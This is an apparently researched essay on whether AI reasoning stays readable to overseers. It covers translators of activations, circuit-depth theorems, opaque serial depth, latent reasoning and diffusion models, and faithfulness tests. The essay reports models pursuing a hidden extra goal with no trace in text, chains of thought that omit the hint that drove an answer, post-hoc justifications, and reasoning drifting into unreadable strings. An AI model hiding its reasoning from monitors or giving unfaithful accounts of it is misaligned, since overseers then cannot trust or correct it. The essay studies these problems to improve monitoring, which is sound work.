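Some unsupported claims may still be true of the model, since an activation can include a guess about what comes next that has no support in the text. Lek and colleagues say they measured agreement with the text rather than with the model's computation. When they trained their own translators, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A different reward, based on how well a description narrowed down the possible activations, limited this increase.

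*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction score can't guarantee a true translation. Suppose the first copy always swapped "yes" and "no", and the second copy learned to swap them back. The score would be unchanged, but a human reader would be wrong every time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) similarly argues that a sentence may identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does.

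Denamganaï then tested whether readers of translations could pick out a true account of a conversation. A score of 0 meant a reader did no better than with mismatched translations, and 100 meant a perfect ranking. When the false accounts described other conversations, readers of the translations for one model scored 58 to 74. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two details, a language model reading the translations scored 12 for one model and about 25 for the other. It scored 92 to 100 when it read the conversation itself.

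Denamganaï also tested reasoning more directly, by giving the models multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, then running them again without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple statistical test on the activations could detect the hint's effect, but the translations never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little of its influence from them. These models were small, and translators for larger ones may do better.

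Even an accurate translation would describe only one moment in a calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show which algorithm a model is running. A perfect translation from the right point in 36 + 59 might read "the sum is near 92", but the reader would still need the graph to learn that a separate calculation supplied the final digit, 5. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at each layer and more reliably finds the intermediate results the model uses. It also shows the stages of a calculation without the links between them.

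### How far opacity is the default

It is well established that ordinary training produces networks whose reasoning nobody can explain at first. The training score doesn't depend on how the network reaches its answers, and researchers had to decode even a tiny network for clock arithmetic after it was trained. If Cammarata's findings hold up, decoding would be easier but still necessary.

Whether the reasoning is also unlike human reasoning depends on the task. Claude's steps from Dallas to Austin and from symptoms to pre-eclampsia were familiar, probably because its training text is full of people making the same connections. For arithmetic, the training text mainly contains problems with answers, or the schoolbook method of working through the digits one at a time. A forward pass is better suited to doing several rough calculations at once, and the arithmetic methods researchers found were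 less familiar. AlphaZero had no human examples, so one would most expect alien ideas in chess, but the grandmasters could learn some of them.

None of these cases shows a network using an inference that people could never follow. They could hardly have shown this, because researchers can describe a method only after decoding it. If inexplicable reasoning exists, it would be among the prompts that gave Lindsey and colleagues no satisfying insight or the ideas that Schut and colleagues discarded. It would look the same as reasoning that nobody has explained yet. The decoded cases are also very short. Most concern a single forward pass, and none comes close to showing how a model finds the central idea of a proof or chooses which experiment to run.

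The individual parts that researchers have found in neural networks so far are mostly small and often easy to state. Leahy's phrase "alien leaps of logic" suggests something closer to the opposite, single inferences too large for a person to follow. Networks are hard to understand because they use so many parts at once and because it is hard to find out how the parts combine.

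## How much a language model can reason without writing it down

People can read the text that a language model writes, but not the computation inside the forward pass that produces each token. A model that can do only a short calculation in one forward pass has to write down intermediate results to solve a long problem, but one that can do a long calculation may leave most of the work out of the text.

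### Why long calculations have to pass through text

A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates every list using what the layer below produced for that token and the ones before it. Information can therefore move up the stack or from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A result that first appears in the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model outputs it as a token, which the software then adds to the input.

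Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model with 60 layers can do one step per layer. The model can't finish the calculation in one forward pass. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it gives the model more tokens to process in parallel but no more layers. The model has to write down a result partway through and continue from there.

Some tasks that look sequential have a shortcut. If somebody shuffles five cups 1,024 times and gives a model the list of shuffles, the model could follow the cups through one shuffle at a time. It could also combine the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, which leaves 512 combined shuffles. Ten such rounds leave only one. Doubling the list adds just one round, but a network with a fixed number of layers still can't do all the rounds if the list is long enough.

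Other tasks seem to have no shortcut. One example is squaring a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 9, 4, 16, 25. Computer scientists conjecture that, with much larger numbers, nobody can skip far ahead in such a sequence without knowing the factors of the divisor.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on tasks that must be solved step by step and tasks that can be solved in parallel. On the step-by-step tasks, the models needed only a few layers if they could write intermediate results, but otherwise needed many layers or failed. A single layer was enough, without any writing, to decide whether a list of 0s and 1s has an even total, which a network can do in parallel.

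### The theorems

Complexity theorists describe this limit with circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Any number of gates can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the calculation takes when as much of it as possible happens in parallel.

Researchers had proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some may be majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) then worked out how this limit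 changes with the amount of text the model writes before answering.

| Tokens of reasoning for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with working memory in proportion to log n |
| In proportion to n | All problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, and possibly some harder ones |
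| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of n |

The table follows from two more general results. If CoT(t) stands for the problems that some transformer can solve with t tokens of reasoning, then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(s) contains those it can solve with about s squares of tape. The left-hand side means that a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine for each token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in at most roughly t² + n² steps.

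Some gaps between the rows depend on unproved conjectures. For example, the third row goes beyond the first only if TC⁰ does not contain every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve. Li and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by assuming that the network rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits, as real networks do. Without a chain of thought, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. With T tokens of reasoning, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Shuffling five objects is provably outside AC⁰, so writing out the reasoning is certain to give such a transformer an advantage on that problem.

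The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also had to alter the standard transformer slightly to prove that it could imitate a Turing machine. Long calculations have to leave a written record, but the more important gap for Leahy's purposes is that this record need not give reasons or make sense to people. A model could satisfy the theorem by writing out the results of a million gates, and a reader would learn little from them.

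### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they can't tell us how much a particular model can reason without writing it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this by opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest calculation a system can do between two points that humans can read.

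To define it exactly, they treat everything the system does, including feeding tokens back in, as one large circuit. Each gate adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or applies a simple function to one number. Somebody then marks the points in the circuit that people can read. For each readable point u, let f_u be the function that computes it from earlier readable points. Then

opaque serial depth = max over u of Depth(f_u)

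Depth(f) is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes f. The number of gates in that circuit may grow no faster than a power of the number of weights. Without this limit, a table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit, and very long calculations would appear to have little depth.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate one as follows:

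1. Start at a readable point and work backwards through the operations that produced it.
2. Give each operation a depth. Multiplying two numbers counts as 1, and adding up n numbers counts as log₂ n, rounded up, because the additions can happen in pairs.
3. Add this to the largest depth among the operation's inputs.
4. Stop on reaching another readable point.
5. Repeat for every readable point and take the largest total.

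Their example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a depth of 2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them up (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2), for a depth of 3. The network's total depth is 9.

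If people could read the four numbers that leave the first hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would run from there to the output, and the opaque serial depth would fall to 7. If they could also read the second hidden layer, the depth would fall to 4. The network would still do the same calculation, but the unreadable stretches would be shorter.

For Gemma 3, a family of openly available language models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the input and output tokens as readable and calculated these upper limits by hand:

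| Model | Upper limit for a text of T tokens | At the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of its extra size adds operations that run in parallel. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the longest path. The limit of 11,662 counts single arithmetic operations. One layer uses hundreds of them, and nobody knows how to convert them into steps of reasoning.

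An automatic calculator that the researchers released gives figures about 28 per cent higher, because it overlooks some ways of combining operations. They used it to suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later reported the opposite pattern using the same tool, with an upper limit of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a slightly larger ordinary version. Because both figures are upper limits, they don't show which design is actually deeper.

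The differences between kinds of system are much larger. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text, D the length of the list of numbers for each token, and K the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with continuous latent reasoning | K × L(log T + log D) |
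| Model with a black-box memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes internal numbers directly from each token to the next, so an unreadable calculation can continue through the whole text. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal numbers back into its first layer instead of turning them into a token. A thousand such steps would raise the limit on unwritten reasoning for the largest Gemma 3 model from about 12,000 operations to about 12 million. A black-box memory stores internal numbers from one conversation to the next. The model can retrieve them, continue the calculation and store the result, so one item in the memory could result from any amount of unreadable calculation.

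These comparisons depend heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "interpretable" has no precise technical definition. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from what they can see at a given point, including questions chosen to make them fail. They also suggest considering how the model was trained. A model that learned to imitate human text will probably use words in their ordinary senses, but heavy training on getting right answers could make this less likely.

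The researchers also point out that a readable point, like a translated activation, shows only one moment of the calculation. A low opaque serial depth limits how much a system could do out of sight, which is useful because people can calculate it from a design before training the model. But it can't show that the written steps produced the answer. The researchers want systems with a high serial depth but a low opaque one, which would reason at length in readable text. That is close to what Leahy asked for, provided the text consists of understandable steps.

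### What models can do without writing

Even a shallow calculation can accomplish a lot if it is wide enough. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks they had to answer without reasoning in text. The tasks included multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations.

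In some runs, the models also had about 100 filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about the problem. It let the network do more computation in parallel, but the network could not write intermediate results in it, so the longest possible chain of steps stayed the same.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
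|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The scores without filler are more striking than the gains from it. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the nested problems without writing any steps, whereas GPT-3 solved less than 2 per cent of EleutherAI's three-level problems when it had to answer at once. The two sets of problems were different, however, and Baherwani and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they ran the models through outside services whose settings they could not control. They also could not insert filler into the answers of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, so both models had to produce their own. Claude Opus 4.6's score on nested arithmetic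 rose by 30 points with filler, but that gain may partly reflect which answers the researchers could count.

Filler can change a model's score for reasons other than giving it room to calculate. Lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced one model's multiplication score to almost nothing, apparently because the model stopped giving short answers. In another experiment, researchers prevented Qwen3-235B's filler tokens from drawing on the question, and in one setting the improvement remained, so it could not have come from calculations about that particular problem at those tokens. Other tests found signs of hidden calculation. On a task that involved counting the variables in a piece of code, a simple statistical model could predict the right answer from the language model's internal numbers at the filler tokens, and its predictions were more accurate for the kinds of filler that improved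 the language model's score.

Baherwani and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second goal that readers of its answers could not see. It had to multiply two numbers but output "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products for which it output "N/A" from 33.5 to 44.5 per cent, without making its other multiplications less accurate. This shows that a model can pursue an extra goal without leaving any sign of the work in text. The extra work was slight, though, because a product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, so the model only had to check the last digit of each number. Filler brought no significant gain with harder conditions, such as the product leaving a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

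The researchers tried to strengthen the effect by training Qwen3-235B with filler. The model came to strongly favor certain kinds, but the training gave filler no lasting advantage. Writing out the reasoning still helps far more than filler does.

Another way to measure unwritten reasoning is by how long a person would need for the hardest problems that a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated this time at about 30 minutes for maths problems solved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute noted that the figure may be too high, because the test problems may have been in the model's training data. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute also reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems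 without visible reasoning.

Better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, seems to explain much of the improvement in models' ability to reason without writing. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that as pretraining improves, models become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

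A limit on sequential steps therefore doesn't determine how hard a problem a model can solve between two tokens. A better-trained model can recall a result that a person would have to derive, or use several approaches at once, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and separately working out the last digit. If a model can do work that would take a person half an hour before it writes anything, a reader who needs the argument may see only the answer. The reader could ask for smaller steps, but the theory no longer guarantees that the model needed them to reach the answer.

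### Models that reason in internal numbers

Some researchers want models to reason without text, partly because each token carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a list of 2,048 16-bit numbers has room for nearly 33,000, although a model could hardly use them all. Writing is also slow, because a model may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning for one question.

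One alternative is to run some of the layers several times before producing a token, a design known as a looped model or recurrent depth. If a 60-layer model ran 20 of its layers four times, its longest path would be 120 layers, with no readable output in between. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, uses a small amount of recurrent depth.

Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a form of continuous latent reasoning, in 2024. Training starts with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces them with hidden steps a few at a time until all are hidden. A later method, CODI, trains one model to reason with both written and hidden steps. When the model is about to answer after hidden reasoning, training pushes its internal numbers towards those it has after written reasoning.

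*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compares both methods with written reasoning in two small language models. The tests were arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles that require following a chain of statements such as "every cat is a mammal".

| Method | Arithmetic, GPT-2 Small | Arithmetic, Llama 3.2 1B | Logic, GPT-2 Small | Logic, Llama 3.2 1B |
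|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8% | 30.1% | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Written steps | 41.6% | 59.4% | 74.2% | 95.2% |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 35.7% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| CODI | 42.2% | 56.0% | 81.6% | 99.0% |

On arithmetic, CODI roughly matched written reasoning with less than half as many tokens, while Coconut did worse. Other researchers had reported a higher score for Coconut with the larger model, but at 45.3 per cent it was still well below written reasoning. On the logic puzzles, both hidden methods beat written reasoning.

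But the advantage on logic did not come from hidden reasoning. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the hidden steps short or removed them, the models almost always gave the same answers to the logic puzzles. The models with hidden steps had also learned from worked solutions, which the models that answered immediately had never seen. To compare the methods fairly, they trained four models that could each answer immediately, with hidden reasoning, or with written reasoning. The gap on logic between hidden reasoning and immediate answers then shrank to at most 0.4 percentage points. On arithmetic, hidden reasoning clearly beat immediate answers in only one of the four models, and written reasoning beat hidden reasoning in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

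These models are tiny by current standards and had only six hidden steps, so larger ones might benefit more. So far, though, the published comparisons show little benefit from giving up readable text beyond saving time and computing power.

### Whether people can read the hidden steps

A hidden step is a list of numbers of the kind the model normally turns into a token. Researchers can therefore check which tokens the model would have been most likely to output at that point, a technique called the logit lens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used it on a question about how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The most likely tokens at Coconut's hidden steps included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

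They searched for whole solutions of this kind among the ten most likely tokens at each step. Depending on the model, they found a correct solution in 65 to 93 per cent of cases where the model's answer was right, and in 24 to 36 per cent where it was wrong. They found solutions to unrelated problems in 2 to 8 per cent of cases, so the method rarely found solutions by chance. The high figures depend on taking some of the numbers from the question. In three of the four models, hidden steps usually contained the results of a calculation but not the numbers that went into it.

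The researchers' second test did not require knowing the solution in advance. They guessed which calculation a hidden step stood for, changed one number in the question, and checked whether the number at that step changed as the guess predicted. For the smaller Coconut model, they found a complete solution for 93 per cent of correct answers if each step had to pass at least one of three checks, and for 67 per cent if it had to pass all three. They found one much less often when the model's answer was wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe concluded that these models mostly follow the expected steps, but accepted that finding a solution in the numbers does not prove that the model used it.

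Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, think this gap is serious. They built a comparison model that went through the same training stages as Coconut but received fixed tokens in place of its own earlier results, so it could not pass results from one hidden step to the next as Coconut is supposed to. Yet its internal numbers matched intermediate results in arithmetic problems more often than CODI's did, although it solved only 26 per cent of the problems and CODI solved 42 per cent. An ordinary model trained in written reasoning also produced similar patterns.

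Hao and colleagues had also suggested something stronger about Coconut, that each hidden step could hold several possible paths through a logic puzzle at once and that the model gradually narrowed them down. But Aswal and colleagues found the same narrowing in the comparison model without feedback. When they kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed.

Their own experiments suggest that the hidden steps do affect answers to arithmetic problems. Removing them cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent and CODI's from 41.8 to 25.6. When the researchers copied all the hidden steps from one question into a run on another, the output moved strongly towards the first question's answer. But in the version with the mixed-up training, removing the steps raised accuracy from 30.8 to 39.1 per cent. On logic puzzles, removing them made almost no difference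 to most of the models, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found.

The two studies disagree more about what their measurements mean than about the measurements themselves. Comparing the logit lens's readings with solutions to unrelated problems is a good check that the lens isn't too permissive, but it can't show whether a model without feedback would contain the same numbers. Changing the question shows that a number changes with the calculation, but not that later steps depend on it. On the evidence so far, people can often read intermediate results in these models, but they can't assume that a readable sequence of results is a record of the steps that produced the answer.

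In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) found that the steps people can read in a model can be steps it actually uses, but only when the sequence is short. They trained a small CODI model on a task that has to be calculated in order. Each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. If the inputs are 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives the answer, 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

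The middle result was readable at all six hidden steps. Liang and Pan then changed an early input, which made the answer wrong, and copied internal numbers from the original run into the new one. Copying the numbers from the start of the hidden reasoning restored the right answer, so those numbers were part of the calculation. Copying the numbers from the later steps had no effect, even though the middle result was just as readable there.

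With three operations, the model represented both intermediate results. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much the model needs to remember. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 50 gives only five possible results, so most of what came before stops mattering. If the divisor is a prime number such as 53, multiplying by anything except zero gives a different result for each starting value, so all the earlier steps still matter. With prime divisors, the model's accuracy fell and the readable steps mostly disappeared. The simple tasks on which hidden reasoning looks clearest may therefore be a poor guide to harder ones.

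A supervisor may not need to reconstruct every step of a model's reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared ways of detecting whether a model had relied on a hint, using models with written and hidden reasoning. How well these methods worked depended more on the task, and on how much access the supervisor had to the model's internal numbers, than on whether the reasoning was in text. But detecting reliance on a hint is much easier than following an argument, and few people outside the company that runs a model can inspect its internal numbers.

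Coconut and CODI also had the advantage of learning from worked solutions that people could read, which later systems may lack. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the logit lens may fail on a model that learns to reason in internal numbers from the start.

### Text diffusion

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, so a later word can influence an earlier one. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a list of internal numbers for each position.

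If people can't read those numbers, the unreadable calculation runs through all 48 revisions. Engels and colleagues then put the upper limit on DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth at 608,016, which is 28.6 times the limit for the Gemma 4 model with the same basic design. In practice, DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the figure by about two thirds. If people can read the numbers, the limit drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

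To find out which case applies, the researchers let the model pass on only the tokens to which it gave a probability above 3 per cent at each position. It did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it had not needed the rest. Even in the first revisions, more than 85 per cent of the tokens kept matched or resembled words that ended up at or near that position. Most of what passes between revisions therefore consists of readable guesses about the text. The researchers attribute this partly to a feature of the design that pushes the internal numbers towards those for real tokens, and they warn that other designs or heavier training on right answers could remove it.

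They also tested how well another model could detect facts about DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its output, and found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. It probably helped that the model writes long answers one block at a time, and each finished block is ordinary text.

The finished text of a block can omit a step the model used to produce it. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the numbers that followed, and only then changed it to "Gold". The 3 is visible in saved intermediate versions of the text, but not in the final answer.

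## Whether the written steps are the ones that produce the answer

DiffusionGemma's finished text left out a digit that the rest of its answer depended on. Leahy's third premise requires a record without such gaps, where the steps people read are the ones that led to the answer.

In his Clearer Thinking interview, Leahy criticised explanations that GPT-4 gave after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can influence it. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether it does, and whether something the text leaves out also influenced the answer.

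### Text a model needs and text it adds

Researchers can't directly compare a model's written steps with the reasoning it actually used, so they test faithfulness by looking for behaviour that faithful text would not produce. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of ordinary questions that can't both have the answer yes, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and wrote a sensible-looking argument each time. This kind of after-the-fact justification occurred in 13 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

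A model's written reasoning can reveal much more about how it reached an answer when the model needed to write the steps down. Asked whether 91 is prime, a model may recall in one forward pass that 91 is 7 × 13. It may still write that 91 is odd, that 3 does not divide it because its digits add up to 10, and that 7 goes into it 13 times. These steps are all true, but the model would have given the same answer without writing them. A model that has to square a number 1,000 times in a row, keeping a remainder each time, depends on the intermediate results it writes down.

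Text that a model needs to reach its answer can look the same as text it doesn't need. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which researchers could work out a model's final answer from its internal numbers long before a reader could tell from the text. Some of the remaining text was probably for show, but the model may have used some of it to check an early guess, which would be useful even though the guess turned out to be right.

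### Planting a hint

Researchers most often test faithfulness by introducing a known influence on a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it in its written reasoning. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of solved multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and they justified it on other grounds without mentioning the pattern.

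Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the test further in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to that option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge that the hint mattered.

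The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledged the hint. It was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so brevity does not explain why they omitted the hint. Rewarding the models for right answers raised the rate somewhat at first, but the rate soon levelled off.

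Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 openly available models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. He did 41,832 runs using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of the cases he could classify. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified 7,161 of those chains of thought (69.7 per cent) as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

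The newer figures are much better than the 2025 ones partly because the tests differed. Young measured 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, where Chen and colleagues had measured 39 per cent. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the hosted version of the model may have changed.

He also classified the same cases a second way. This method first searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said", then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

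| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | According to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody took this answer from a private database | 79.4% | 88.4% |

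The professor's row shows why the two methods disagree. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but the judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A chain of thought can include an expert's preference for option C and a chemistry argument for C without any statement that the expert's opinion decided the answer. A reader would then know about the hint but not how it affected the answer.

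Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. With a rough keyword search, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought and about 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option without asking for their reasons, so a short answer would often omit the hint anyway.

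The kind of hint also matters. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A misleading hint, unlike a helpful one, conflicts with what the model works out for itself, which may give it something to write about.

These tests have two weaknesses as evidence about long reasoning. Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, so some models may have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, and written reasoning that didn't mention the hint would then have been accurate. More importantly, a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing any steps. The tests therefore measure what models write beyond what they need to reach the answer, and a poor score doesn't show that the written steps play no part in a long calculation.

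### Cutting and changing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether written steps affect an answer by changing the steps. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 by adding 340 and 68. An experimenter can replace 340 with 350 and let the model continue. If the model uses the written number, it will answer 418. If it still answers 408, it either corrected the error or got the answer another way.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran a large set of such tests on Claude models in 2023. They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer at once, inserted mistakes, and reworded the text. The models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. This fits the distinction between needed and added text, because a model gains little from written steps on a question it can already answer without them.

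A model that reaches the right answer despite a mistake planted in its written steps may still be using those steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) classifies recoveries from such mistakes as faithful or unfaithful. In a faithful recovery, the model points out the error in its text and corrects it. In an unfaithful one, the model reaches the right answer although the text still contains the error, so a reader who followed the steps would reach a different conclusion. The paper also reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and don't reveal how it works internally.

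A chain of thought can pass all of these tests and still mislead. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a biased argument for option C, and the model then chooses C because of that argument. Cutting or changing the argument would change the answer, so each written step helped produce it. But the text doesn't mention the hint that led the model to argue for C. A causal trace has to include the steps and what shaped them, so researchers need both kinds of test.

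### Rewording the reasoning

Written steps might also help a model through something other than their meaning. For instance, a model could learn to write a numbered list when it computes that the answer is probably even and a bulleted list when the answer is probably odd, then use the list's format later to produce the answer. The text would influence the answer, but a person reading it for its meaning would not see how.

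In 2025, Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether the exact wording of a model's reasoning carries useful information. He took 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. He then trained one copy of the underlying model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, to imitate the originals, and another copy to imitate the reworded versions. If the exact wording had carried useful information, the second copy should have learned less, but the two did almost equally well on a standard set of mathematics problems.

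Results were slightly worse when the rewording model reworded the text in pieces, which changed the text's style more. Roger estimated that even if rewording destroyed only a fifth of any information hidden in the wording, such information could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. He also trained a weaker model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. This gave the model many extra tokens but no readable reasoning, and it performed poorly.

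For this model and this kind of problem, then, the answers seem to have depended mostly on the meaning of the text. This is some of the best evidence for Leahy's third premise, but the experiment covered only mathematics, where the steps are often needed and easy to state. The rewording may also have preserved patterns that nobody thought to look for. And if the model used a word in an unusual sense, a synonym might have carried that sense too.

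### Reasoning that people can no longer read

Claude's mathematical reasoning was in ordinary English. Other models' reasoning has drifted away from ordinary English during reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many problems and makes it more likely to repeat what it wrote in successful attempts. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". It used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times more often in its answers to difficult science questions than the word appears in ordinary web text. Apollo Research, which tests models for safety, found that 0.55 per cent of the reasoning tokens of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. Many of these tokens were foreign words that made sense within an English sentence.

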